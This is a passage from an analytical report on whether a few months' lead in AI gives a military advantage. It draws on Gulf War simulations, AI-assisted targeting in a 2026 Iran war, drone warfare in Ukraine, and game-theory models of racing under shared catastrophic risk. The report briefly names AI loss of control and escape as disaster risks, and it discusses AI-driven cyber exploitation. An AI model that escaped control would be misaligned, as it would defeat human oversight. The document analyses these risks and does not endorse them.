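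The theory also implies that if military AI is mostly commercial AI, rivals will soon have it too, and being first will be worth little. If the most important software is purely military, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle, rivals will find it harder to copy and the advantage will last longer. Horowitz left open which would happen. Today's models are commercial products, but the data and connections that make them useful in a headquarters are mostly military, so the length of the advantage may vary by use.

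### Why the 1991 victory was so one-sided

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that technology alone cannot explain the American-led coalition's low losses in the Gulf War, though many people took the war as proof that better technology wins wars with few casualties. The coalition sent 795,000 troops against Iraq and lost about 240, fewer than one in 3,000. Even the best published forecast of losses had been about three times too high. US Marines fought in tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights or the new armor and guns of the Army's M1A1, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's desert training center, M1A1 units almost always lost mock battles against American troops playing an enemy with the same type of tank as Iraq's best units.

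Iraqi incompetence alone can't explain the result either. Earlier wars had also matched skilled attackers against much less skilled defenders, but the attackers' loss rates in those wars were at least ten times higher.

Biddle's explanation is that the new technology made mistakes far more damaging. At the Battle of 73 Easting, an American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes during a sandstorm. Thermal sights let the American crews see through the sand. But the Iraqi vehicles were visible only because they were parked on the surface behind loose heaps of sand, which stood out on the flat desert and did not stop tank rounds. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, and many crews were out of their vehicles because they had learned during weeks of bombing to shelter elsewhere.

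Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had rebuilt the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation. They could then refight it with one thing changed at a time:

| Changes from the real battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in properly | about 2 |
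| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans advance in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, even with all their technology. A tank crew dug in below ground level stays hidden until it sees a target, so attackers can't spot it with long-range sights until they are close. When the Americans were clumsy, their losses rose more than tenfold, even though the Iraqis still made both mistakes.

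Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled forces but has much less effect between equally skilled ones. If so, a technical lead is worth least against skilled opponents, the ones planners worry about most. The table also shows, however, that correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis, so a defender facing a big technical lead has to make almost no mistakes, which few armies manage.

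These simulations cover one battle on flat ground, and Biddle does not treat them as a substitute for real fighting. The evidence from the Marines and the training center supports the same conclusion, which makes the argument more convincing than the simulations alone would.

AI might not follow this pattern. An AI model could check a defensive plan and flag that no sentries are posted, which a thermal sight cannot do. If AI can supply some of the skill that an army lacks, even an adequate model could save a trailing state from the mistakes that ruined Iraq. The leading state could use its own models to find the mistakes its rival still makes. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

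### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports on one screen, picks out possible targets and drafts plans. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them.

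American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts this at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's AI chief gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. However, *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) attributes a count of the same size to American and Israeli forces together.

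Staff used the system a lot. At one point it processed about 20 billion tokens in a day, roughly as many as 80,000 heavy individual users would get through. But these figures do not show what difference the system made. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war, and in April it declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff could have handled without it.

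Even the role of particular models is in dispute. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank the first day's targets. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that forces were using Claude extensively but that it did not draw up target lists. Both sides have reasons to describe Claude's part as they do, and the records are secret.

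One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children; other counts are higher. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible and that the intelligence was out of date. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people rather than AI, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes reports of faults in the databases behind the strike. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, although members of Congress say an investigator submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent.

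These accounts may be compatible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have made things worse even if it did not produce the bad intelligence, because it sped up decisions based on that intelligence and left less time to check it. If that is right, a better model would have saved the school only if it had also been given better data or the job of checking for errors.

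More disappointingly, fast targeting did not win the war. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. That month, Shuker and Milburn (2026) wrote in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace." In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

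Iran had no comparable AI, so the war was an easy test of the American lead. The lead probably helped American forces hit more targets sooner, but the United States did not achieve its aims. Perhaps no air campaign could have achieved them, so the outcome doesn't show that AI was useless. It does suggest that a lead of several months over an opponent much stronger than Iran, such as China, would not be enough by itself.

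### Ukraine and Russia: how long each advantage lasts

Drone pilots in Ukraine steer by radio, and jamming cuts the link as the drone nears its target. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began to get around this with AI. The pilot picks out the target from beyond the jammers' range, and a vision model then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the target. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that Russia regained an advantage in 2025 by guiding drones through fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Ukraine's advantage had lasted about a year, and Russia didn't need AI to solve the same problem.

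Ruzic describes a similar pace on the Russian side. When crews report that the Lancet drone has too little range or explosive power, its makers respond within weeks. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets, but this figure is suspect because Russia is a party to the war. Ruzic puts a full cycle of adaptation at 6 to 18 months, whereas a Western defense program typically takes 5 to 10 years to move from concept to use.

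At that pace, a combat aircraft that takes fifteen years to enter service would be 10 to 30 rounds of countermeasures out of date by then. The real number would be lower because countermeasures develop more slowly in peacetime, but the aircraft's designers still cannot know which ones it will meet.

Older methods of hiding also still work. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Vision models have probably improved since then. Even so, Biddle would have predicted the drone maker's complaint, because a careful opponent can hide from sensors.

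### China's route from civilian industry to the armed forces

The Chinese company DJI became the world's largest drone maker by selling camera drones to photographers. Consumers paid for the development, and military uses followed at little extra cost. A column in Semafor argues that China now does this systematically, as the United States once did, and estimates that China makes about 80 percent of the world's drone components.

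The column gives similar examples for AI. Within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, the state arms maker Norinco had put a DeepSeek-based system into an autonomous combat vehicle. Beihang University filed patents for using DeepSeek to control drone swarms. Researchers at another university said that their planning system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These examples show that Chinese institutions try out new models quickly, but a patent or a demonstration does not show that ordinary units have the equipment or can use it under fire.

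Ruzic describes three models for adopting military AI. The Western model puts legal compliance and low technical risk first, and produces excellent equipment slowly and in small numbers. The Russian model accepts failures and learns from combat. In the Chinese model, the state sets technical standards and directs commercial AI into military use, which Ruzic thinks could combine Western sophistication with Russian speed. Ukraine's wartime system is a separate case. It depends on volunteers, donations and engineers working beside the troops, and no country could copy it in peacetime.

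The comparison is weakest on China, where Ruzic relied on public evidence. One example is a proposal in the Chinese military's newspaper to attack during the delays that Western forces build in for human review. It shows that Chinese writers have noticed those delays, but not that Chinese units are faster.

The Cipher Brief goes further and calls an American lead of a few months in models effectively meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't quite follow, since the Chinese armed forces may take years too. If adoption time is the time from a model's release to its military use, then

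military lead = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

Suppose one state's models are six months ahead of its rival's. If both sides take five years to adopt a model, the military lead is also six months. If the leading state takes five years and its rival takes eighteen months, the rival fields the capability three years earlier, despite its inferior models. If the leading state takes one month, as the Pentagon now intends, and the rival still takes eighteen, the leading state is almost two years ahead. The eighteen months and five years come from Ruzic, who compares wartime changes to a drone with whole Western weapon programs, so the real difference is probably smaller. The one-month target is plausible for office software but much less so for a weapon. The Pentagon also missed its July 2026 deadline for showing results from its main AI projects, according to Kane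 and Chaudhry.

The purge of China's senior officers is another reason to doubt that China will adopt military AI quickly. President Xi Jinping has dismissed at least 53 percent of three- and four-star officers since 2024, according to John Culver in *Who holds the advantage?*, for which Brookings asked three specialists in 2026 to compare American and Chinese forces. Adoption depends on commanders willing to try new methods, and the purge might well discourage them, though it could also remove officers who were obstructing change.

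### What three specialists say about the balance

Culver, Bruce Jones and Michael O'Hanlon gave Brookings different answers. O'Hanlon thinks China is "not even close to parity" and lists ten areas in which American forces lead, from stealth to special operations. Jones thinks China has eroded the American technological lead almost everywhere at or above the sea's surface, and has the advantage in surface warfare and air defense near its coast. Culver sees American advantages worldwide, but thinks China's are more relevant to a war over Taiwan.

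The assessments differ partly because they address different questions. O'Hanlon mostly compares two whole armed forces, while the other two consider a war near China, where American supply lines are long and Chinese missiles can reach every American base. But some of the disagreement is real. Jones counts space as a critical American advantage, while Culver thinks the two sides have become comparable there. O'Hanlon places great weight on American combat experience. Ruzic thinks American forces test in laboratories while others learn in battle, although American forces have fought far more than Chinese ones in recent decades.

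All three agree that the United States leads under the sea. Culver warns that this lead could shrink quickly, since almost half of the Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines belong to a class whose newest boat dates from 1996. None of them names better AI models as an advantage that would decide a war, and O'Hanlon considers China equal or nearly equal in most digital capabilities. Specialists on ships and missiles may be slow to notice a change in software, but their assessments don't support the expectation that a lead in models would outweigh China's missiles and shipyards.

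### Good-enough models in large numbers

Many military tasks don't need the best model. A drone that has to follow a tank for the last few hundred meters needs a small model that runs on a cheap chip and keeps working when the enemy cuts its communications. The largest frontier models run in data centers, so a lead in them may never improve the drone. Grossman and Goldman argue that a working model in the field always beats a better one still in the laboratory.

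A trailing state can then make up for lower quality with numbers. Suppose the leading state's drones hit 80 percent of the time and the trailing state's hit 50 percent. The leader gets 80 hits from 100 drones, and its rival gets the same from 160. If the rival can build many more drones, the better model gives the leader no overall advantage. In 2018, Horowitz expected a similar result if leads in AI proved hard to keep, with both sides fielding systems of about the same quality and competing on quantity again. This would undermine an offset strategy, which relies on better quality to make up for smaller numbers.

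Ruzic bases the argument on cost. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 attack drone that destroys one costs a tenth as much. The example assumes that every cheap drone hits, but even if only one in ten did, the cost per target would equal the Reaper's. The comparison is only a rough guide because it leaves out the Reaper's missiles, its value for surveillance and the separate aircraft that finds targets for the cheap drone.

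Culver thinks many of the drones that succeeded in Ukraine would be irrelevant in a war over Taiwan, because they can't fly far enough, unless Chinese troops were already fighting on the island. But China also has longer-range military drones, and its advantage in numbers extends to missiles and ships. Culver believes that if a war depends on who runs out of key munitions first, China will almost certainly have the advantage. Fast AI targeting could even make that problem worse for the United States, because software can add targets to a list much faster than factories can build missiles to hit them. The United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran, according to Boot.

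Not every trailing state can mass-produce, and leading states can do it too. Britain, for example, increased its drone deliveries to Ukraine from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. The argument works for China because China is the larger manufacturer, but would be much weaker for a small country with good programmers and few factories.

### Where a few months could still be decisive

Running more copies of a weaker model doesn't help when it can't do the task at all. The best candidate for such a task is cyber operations, meaning attacks on an opponent's computer systems and the defense of one's own. Kimi K3, for example, scored zero on the July 2026 exploit benchmark.

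Cyber operations also avoid most of the delays in adopting better models. They need no new aircraft or factories, and a specialist unit can start using a new model soon after getting it. The same flaw may exist in thousands of computers, and the state that finds it first can repair its own systems and break into its opponent's systems until the opponent repairs them too. It could also leave hidden access for use in a later war, so a lead of a few months might remain useful for years after the rival's models had caught up.

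The advantage may be smaller than this suggests. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking within about five months. Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialized models found some of the same serious flaws Mythos had found, although a flaw is usually easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. Culver and O'Hanlon both rate China highly as a cyber power, whatever its models can do. Breaking into a system also does not guarantee winning a battle, since defenders can often restore their computers and an attacker who uses a flaw may reveal it.

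A five-month window also matters only if a war happens during it, the leading state is prepared to start one, or the access that state gains survives later repairs. A planner choosing ships for the 2040s cannot count on any of these.

More general AI could open other gaps of this kind. If a new model made submarines easy to find, for example, it would threaten the one advantage on which all three Brookings specialists agree. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether AI that matched people across most tasks would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more actors. In 2018, Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to lock in its advantage before others caught up. That judgment would be less secure if AI began to speed up AI research. But even a small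 chance of being locked out might alarm a trailing state enough to affect what it builds now.

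## Formal models: when the trailing side gambles

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study whether fear of losing a race makes the trailing side gamble. They reduce the race to a few quantities, such as the size of the gap and the value of winning, and work out what each side would do if it always chose its best option. These models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and can't predict a particular government's decision. In this field, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

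### When risk costs nothing

An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minutes often swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, models this kind of intuition with two rivals who race indefinitely. Each chooses between a technology that advances steadily and one whose progress varies a lot. Under certain conditions, the leader picks the steady technology and the laggard picks the variable one.

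In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson 2004), players can choose how much the gap between them varies but not how it changes on average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead, because there is a limit to how much they can lose by falling further behind or gain by getting further ahead.

As an invented example, suppose complete dominance is worth 1 to a state, and being 12, 24 or 36 months behind is worth 0.20, 0.05 or 0.02. A state that is 24 months behind can start a project that is equally likely to narrow or widen the gap by 12 months. The average gap stays the same, but the average value of the state's position rises from 0.05 to 0.11. The leading state's position is worth 1 minus the trailing state's, so trading a 24-month lead for an even chance of a 12- or 36-month lead lowers its average value from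 0.95 to 0.89.

Cabral and Anderson give a simple condition under which both players in this model take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon pulls away. Other work on patents and contests has broadly similar findings about the weaker side. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that weak contestants should maximize variability and strong ones should minimize it, although in some contests a moderate amount of risk is best.

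Gambling looks attractive in these models partly because the gamble is as good on average as the steady choice. Real long shots are often worse on average, but *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016) gives a reason to choose one anyway. Two firms compete to make the best product, and each can use a standard method or a "crazy" one that succeeds less often. The crazy method always costs the same, but the standard method becomes more expensive the further a firm falls behind, because the firm has to acquire everything the leader already knows. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method.

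Andrews's example is the search for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) that work at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s most experts expected to find them among organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, two IBM researchers in Zurich, would have needed years to catch up in that field, so they tried a class of ceramics that almost nobody thought promising. Their material beat the previous temperature record by a wide margin.

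In Andrews's model, a follower with only the standard method cuts its effort as the gap grows. If it also has the crazy method, it keeps trying however far behind it is. Export controls on AI chips make the standard method more expensive for a trailing state, so they could lead it to try unconventional methods sooner. But an unconventional method need not be dangerous. If the superconductor researchers had failed, they would have wasted their time but harmed nobody else.

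### When a gamble can harm both sides

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. They found that a state can be most reckless when it is somewhat behind, rather than level or far behind. They compare such a state to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level can win honestly, and those far behind have accepted defeat, but a runner who is somewhat behind may still win by cutting corners, and only that way.

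The result depends on enmity, which is how bad each side thinks it would be if the other won. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A win is worth 1 to the trailing state, a disaster is worth −1 and a loss is worth L. The safe route wins with probability q. The risky route has a probability r = 0.1 of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't cause one, it wins with probability q′. The state should gamble if

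(1 − r)[q′ + (1 − q′)L] − r > q + (1 − q)L

The left side is the average value of the risky route, and the right side is the average value of the safe one. The table gives both values for three sizes of gap.

| Trailing state's position | Chance of winning, safe (q) | Chance of winning, risky (q′) | L = 0: safe / risky | L = −0.8: safe / risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity | 45% | 55% | **0.45** / 0.40 | 0.01 / **0.07** |
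| Middling gap | 5% | 25% | 0.05 / **0.13** | −0.71 / **−0.42** |
| Far behind | 0% | 5% | **0** / −0.06 | −0.80 / **−0.74** |

If L is 0, the state gambles only when it is moderately behind. Near parity, the safe route is already good enough, and far behind, the risky route adds too little. If L is −0.8, a loss is almost as bad as a disaster, so the state gambles in all three positions.

Rearranging the condition makes the reason clearer. Let g be the increase in the overall chance of winning, (1 − r)q′ − q. The state gambles if

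g × (1 − L) > r × (1 + L)

Here 1 − L is how much better a win is for the state than a loss, and 1 + L is how much worse a disaster is than a loss. With L = 0, a 10 percent risk of disaster is worth taking only if it adds more than 10 percentage points to the chance of winning. The gamble adds 17.5 points at the middling gap and 4.5 points in the other two positions. With L = −0.8, an increase of just over 1 point is enough.

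Even then, a state with almost no chance should not gamble. If the state far behind won only 1 percent of the time by taking the risky route, the gamble would add 0.9 points, and the state would do better to accept defeat.

### How Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model works

The illustration covers one decision by one state. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, both states decide repeatedly and learn over time. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, deployment is completely safe and always works, which gives states a good reason to wait.

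A win is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a loss −e, where e is enmity, between 0 and 1. On this scale, L = 0 in the illustration corresponds to enmity of 0.5, and L = −0.8 to enmity of 0.9.

A simplified version of the trailing state's choice shows what matters. If the state is sure to lose by waiting, waiting is worth −e. Suppose one attempt at deployment has a probability p of ending the race, by either victory or disaster, and a probability d of disaster. The attempt is worth −d − (1 − p)e, which is better than −e if

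e × p > d

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, d is 0.11. With enmity of 0.5, the trailing state should deploy only if the attempt has more than a 22 percent chance of ending the race. With enmity of 0.9, that threshold falls to about 12 percent.

The full model adds the leading state's reactions, but the result still depends on e × p. If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. If it is somewhat higher, the trailing state waits while it is behind, and catching up raises the danger because both states then deploy. If it is higher still, the trailing state deploys its best version while it is behind, and catching up lowers the danger because the state can then compete using a version it understands better.

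Extending a small lead may therefore make a careful but hostile rival reckless, while extending it much further may make the rival give up. If a state that was hopelessly behind starts to catch up, it may first become reckless, then more careful as the gap narrows. The leading state may also become less careful, because winning quickly removes the chance that its rival will cause a disaster later.

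Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. That version is closer to what happened at the Soviet reactor at Mayak, where the harm fell on Soviet workers.

They also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, deploying the most capable version carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. Both states wait while one is ahead and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level, so the race ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If researchers reduce the risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most capable version at once, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent. This reversal is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be deploying their most capable versions, in which case safer technology lowers the chance of disaster.

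### What a claim of superiority does to beliefs

A superiority claim can change how far behind a trailing state thinks it is, even if the true gap stays the same. In the illustration with L = 0, a rival near parity plays safe, but it gambles if the leading state convinces it that the gap is middling and gives up if convinced that the gap is hopeless.

The same claim, which officials hope will discourage a rival, may also make losing look worse. The White House has promised "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, and a rival could reasonably read this as describing what would happen if it lost. That would lower L and could lead the rival to gamble, as it does at all three gaps when L = −0.8.

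Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how races change when states know more or less about each other's capability. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain if that state wins, and 1, which prevents it. Each unit of safety a state adds reduces its performance by one unit.

Better performance improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. Races decided by small leads are usually more dangerous, because a state can then greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

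Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one first.

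They compared three conditions:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Neither state knows even its own capability. Each has an even chance of being behind and can't tell whether cutting safety would help. This is never more dangerous than the private condition, though it is also the least realistic.
- **Private capabilities.** Each state knows only its own. Weak states cut safety most, and the danger is that one of them wins.
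- **Public capabilities.** Both states know both. The danger is greatest when the states turn out to be close, because each then cuts safety to get past the other.

In the main example, public capabilities are safer than private ones if decisiveness (m) is below 6, and more dangerous if it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, a small lead has little effect on the outcome, so knowing that the race is close does not lead to drastic cuts in safety.

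In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, a close race becomes dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.9. The trailing state then prefers winning to losing as long as its safety is more than a tenth of the leading state's. To stay ahead, the leading state has to cut its safety to its lead divided by enmity. A lead of 0.45 leaves it with safety of 0.5, and a lead of 0.09 leaves it with safety of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9 or more, it can be completely safe.

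Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states compete less if they learn they are far apart. But in this extreme case only the leading state becomes more careful, and the trailing state's safety never rises above 0.1, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the model because only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the outcome, the risk rose.

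### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to the missile scare of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles to try to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The Americans could not check the claim, feared that they were weak and rushed to build missiles. That fear explains the early rush, but not the buildup that followed. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead and that the Soviet threat had been exaggerated, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. It may have planned some of them before 1961, but most of the buildup came afterward.

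The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 is a better match. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its delayed program and launched a satellite four months later. However, satellites carried little risk of a shared disaster, so the case shows faster competition rather than a dangerous gamble.

South Africa, the example of secrecy, completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race. It may have, but it's hard to name a rival that was able and willing to race South Africa for a bomb.

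Both sides can learn a lot from public tests about released AI models, but much less about models that companies have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the delay between building a model and deploying it. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so the company has more to gain by abandoning joint restraint.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer's public warning about a new capability. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it may also lead a rival to rush its own research.

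### Would a worse disaster make states hold back?

If a technology could destroy both states, it seems that neither should race to build it. Two papers from 2026 disagree about this.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Each state either races or pauses. The model assumes a 15 percent chance of disaster if a racing state wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. C is the harm from a disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

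The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on C and the size of the gap. In Preemption, both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each pauses if it is sure the other will, but both race if either expects the other to race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races.

The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and small leads matter a lot. "Well ahead" means the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

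| Cost of disaster (C) | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption: both race | Preemption: both race |
| 2 | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: only the trailing state races |
| 5 | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |
| 10 | Safe Harmony: both pause | Safe Harmony: both pause |

A lead has opposite effects in the two middle rows. When C is 5, a lead solves the problem of trust, because the leading state would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival then prefers to pause too. When C is 2, a lead prevents a joint pause. Evenly matched states will pause together if C is at least about 1.6, but when one state is well ahead, the trailing state will join a pause only if C is at least about 3.6.

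That threshold rises with the gap, up to about 4.2. Below its threshold, even a state hopelessly far behind keeps racing, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model such states give up. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's safety, so a distant state that races and loses harms nobody and has no reason to stop. In Stafford and colleagues' model, any state that deploys can cause a disaster, whether or not it was likely to win.

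Racing also becomes less attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if states are less certain that superintelligence can be built. Roussel and colleagues think states may be moving toward a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They point to open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence of growing concern is little guide to how much power leaders would give up to avoid the danger. C is also the same for both states in the model, although a trailing state may well take the danger less seriously than the leading one.

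### Tan's "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Tan's model, the size of the disaster has no effect on when states deploy AGI, even if it would destroy both states.

Suppose AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other state. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a disaster of size D. The two outcomes a state compares are

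- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines and cancels out, so the state should deploy first if πV > I, however large D is.

For example, let π be 0.8, I be 1 and D be 20. Each state prefers to deploy first once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds 6.25. Between those values, both states rush to deploy even though each expects deployment to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger. If D is 200, the states still rush once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment isn't worthwhile until V exceeds 51.25.

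Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so it has more reason to hold back the more destructive a war would be. In the AGI model, a state that refrains still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails.

States that think they are more careful than their rivals have an even stronger reason to rush. Suppose a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. If the harm from a disaster, D, is 20, going first reduces the expected harm by 20 × 0.05 = 1. That equals the cost of deployment, so the state should go first however little AGI is worth. The reduction grows with D, so the worse such a state expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to go first.

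### Why the two models disagree

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it wins, there is no disaster. In Tan's model, waiting makes a state no safer, because its rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. Tan attributes the difference from a similar RAND model to timing, since the RAND model covers whether to cooperate before a race begins and Tan's covers whether to deploy during one.

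The assumption about the rival seems more important. The disaster term cancels only if the rival is ready to deploy and certain to do so. In Tan's formula, AGI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety. If the rival needed another year before it could deploy, the leading state could spend that year reducing the risk, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

So Tan's result poorly describes a race with a clear lead. Tan accepts that a leading state could slow down if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from deployment. But if the same monitoring showed the trailing state that its rival was about to win, the trailing state might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

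*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rivals that respond to each other's restraint. Two firms improve a technology at the same speed, and the danger grows as the technology improves. Either can stop for good, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each sees at once when the other stops, they don't race forever, because at some point each knows that if it stops, its rival will too. They also stop earlier when the technology is more dangerous. In one example, neither firm goes beyond a technology level of about 3.5, and doubling the danger lowers that limit to about 1.7.

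If news of a stop travels slowly, however, endless racing can sustain itself. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains until the rival finds out. The firms also race until there is a disaster if each thinks the other will probably never stop. With more trust, they may either stop or race forever, and with a lot of trust, endless racing becomes unlikely.

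Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but note that their model may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, a government's promise to always stay ahead could do harm regardless of the size of the gap, because it gives the rival a reason to believe that the government will never stop competing.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

Stafford and colleagues assume that any state in an AI race can cause a disaster. This is more realistic than assuming that only the winner can, because a trailing state can deploy the models it has, and some of the worst dangers, such as a mistaken warning of attack or an AI system that escapes control, don't require the best model. Under this assumption, a distant rival is more likely to give up, but a capable rival that is somewhat behind is more worrying.

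The assumption of a decisive prize is harder to judge. Every model of a race between states that includes a shared disaster gives the winner a large advantage. So far, rivals have matched particular AI advances within about a year, which suggests that losing one round is not very damaging. In the illustration, if a loss were worth 0.5 instead of 0, even the state at a middling gap would play safe. But if AI took over most AI research, a short lead might grow until the trailing state could no longer catch up. The trailing state's decision depends on whether its leaders expect this, rightly or wrongly.

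The formal models don't define a middling gap in months, because their knowledge levels and performance scores have no equivalent in calendar time or on CAISI's scale. A state that is six to nine months behind in general-purpose AI models, and level on some tasks, looks more like Stafford and colleagues' capable laggard than like a state with no hope. That is the dangerous position if enmity is high. The comparison is tentative, because a state that can build a good AI model may not have a real chance of decisive victory with it.

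The models also leave out choices that real states have. In most of them a state picks one action at a time, whereas Russia paid for less risky weapons alongside Burevestnik and Poseidon. A state that funds both kinds loses less by gambling, but also has less need for the gamble to succeed. A state can also seek an advantage outside AI, much as China answered American aircraft with missiles. Stafford and colleagues expect states to prefer such alternatives to ruinous spending on a single technology.

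Finally, every model assumes that a state's leaders weigh the odds correctly and act as a single decision-maker. Leaders who have just learned that they are behind may take more or less risk than the model treats as optimal, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race.

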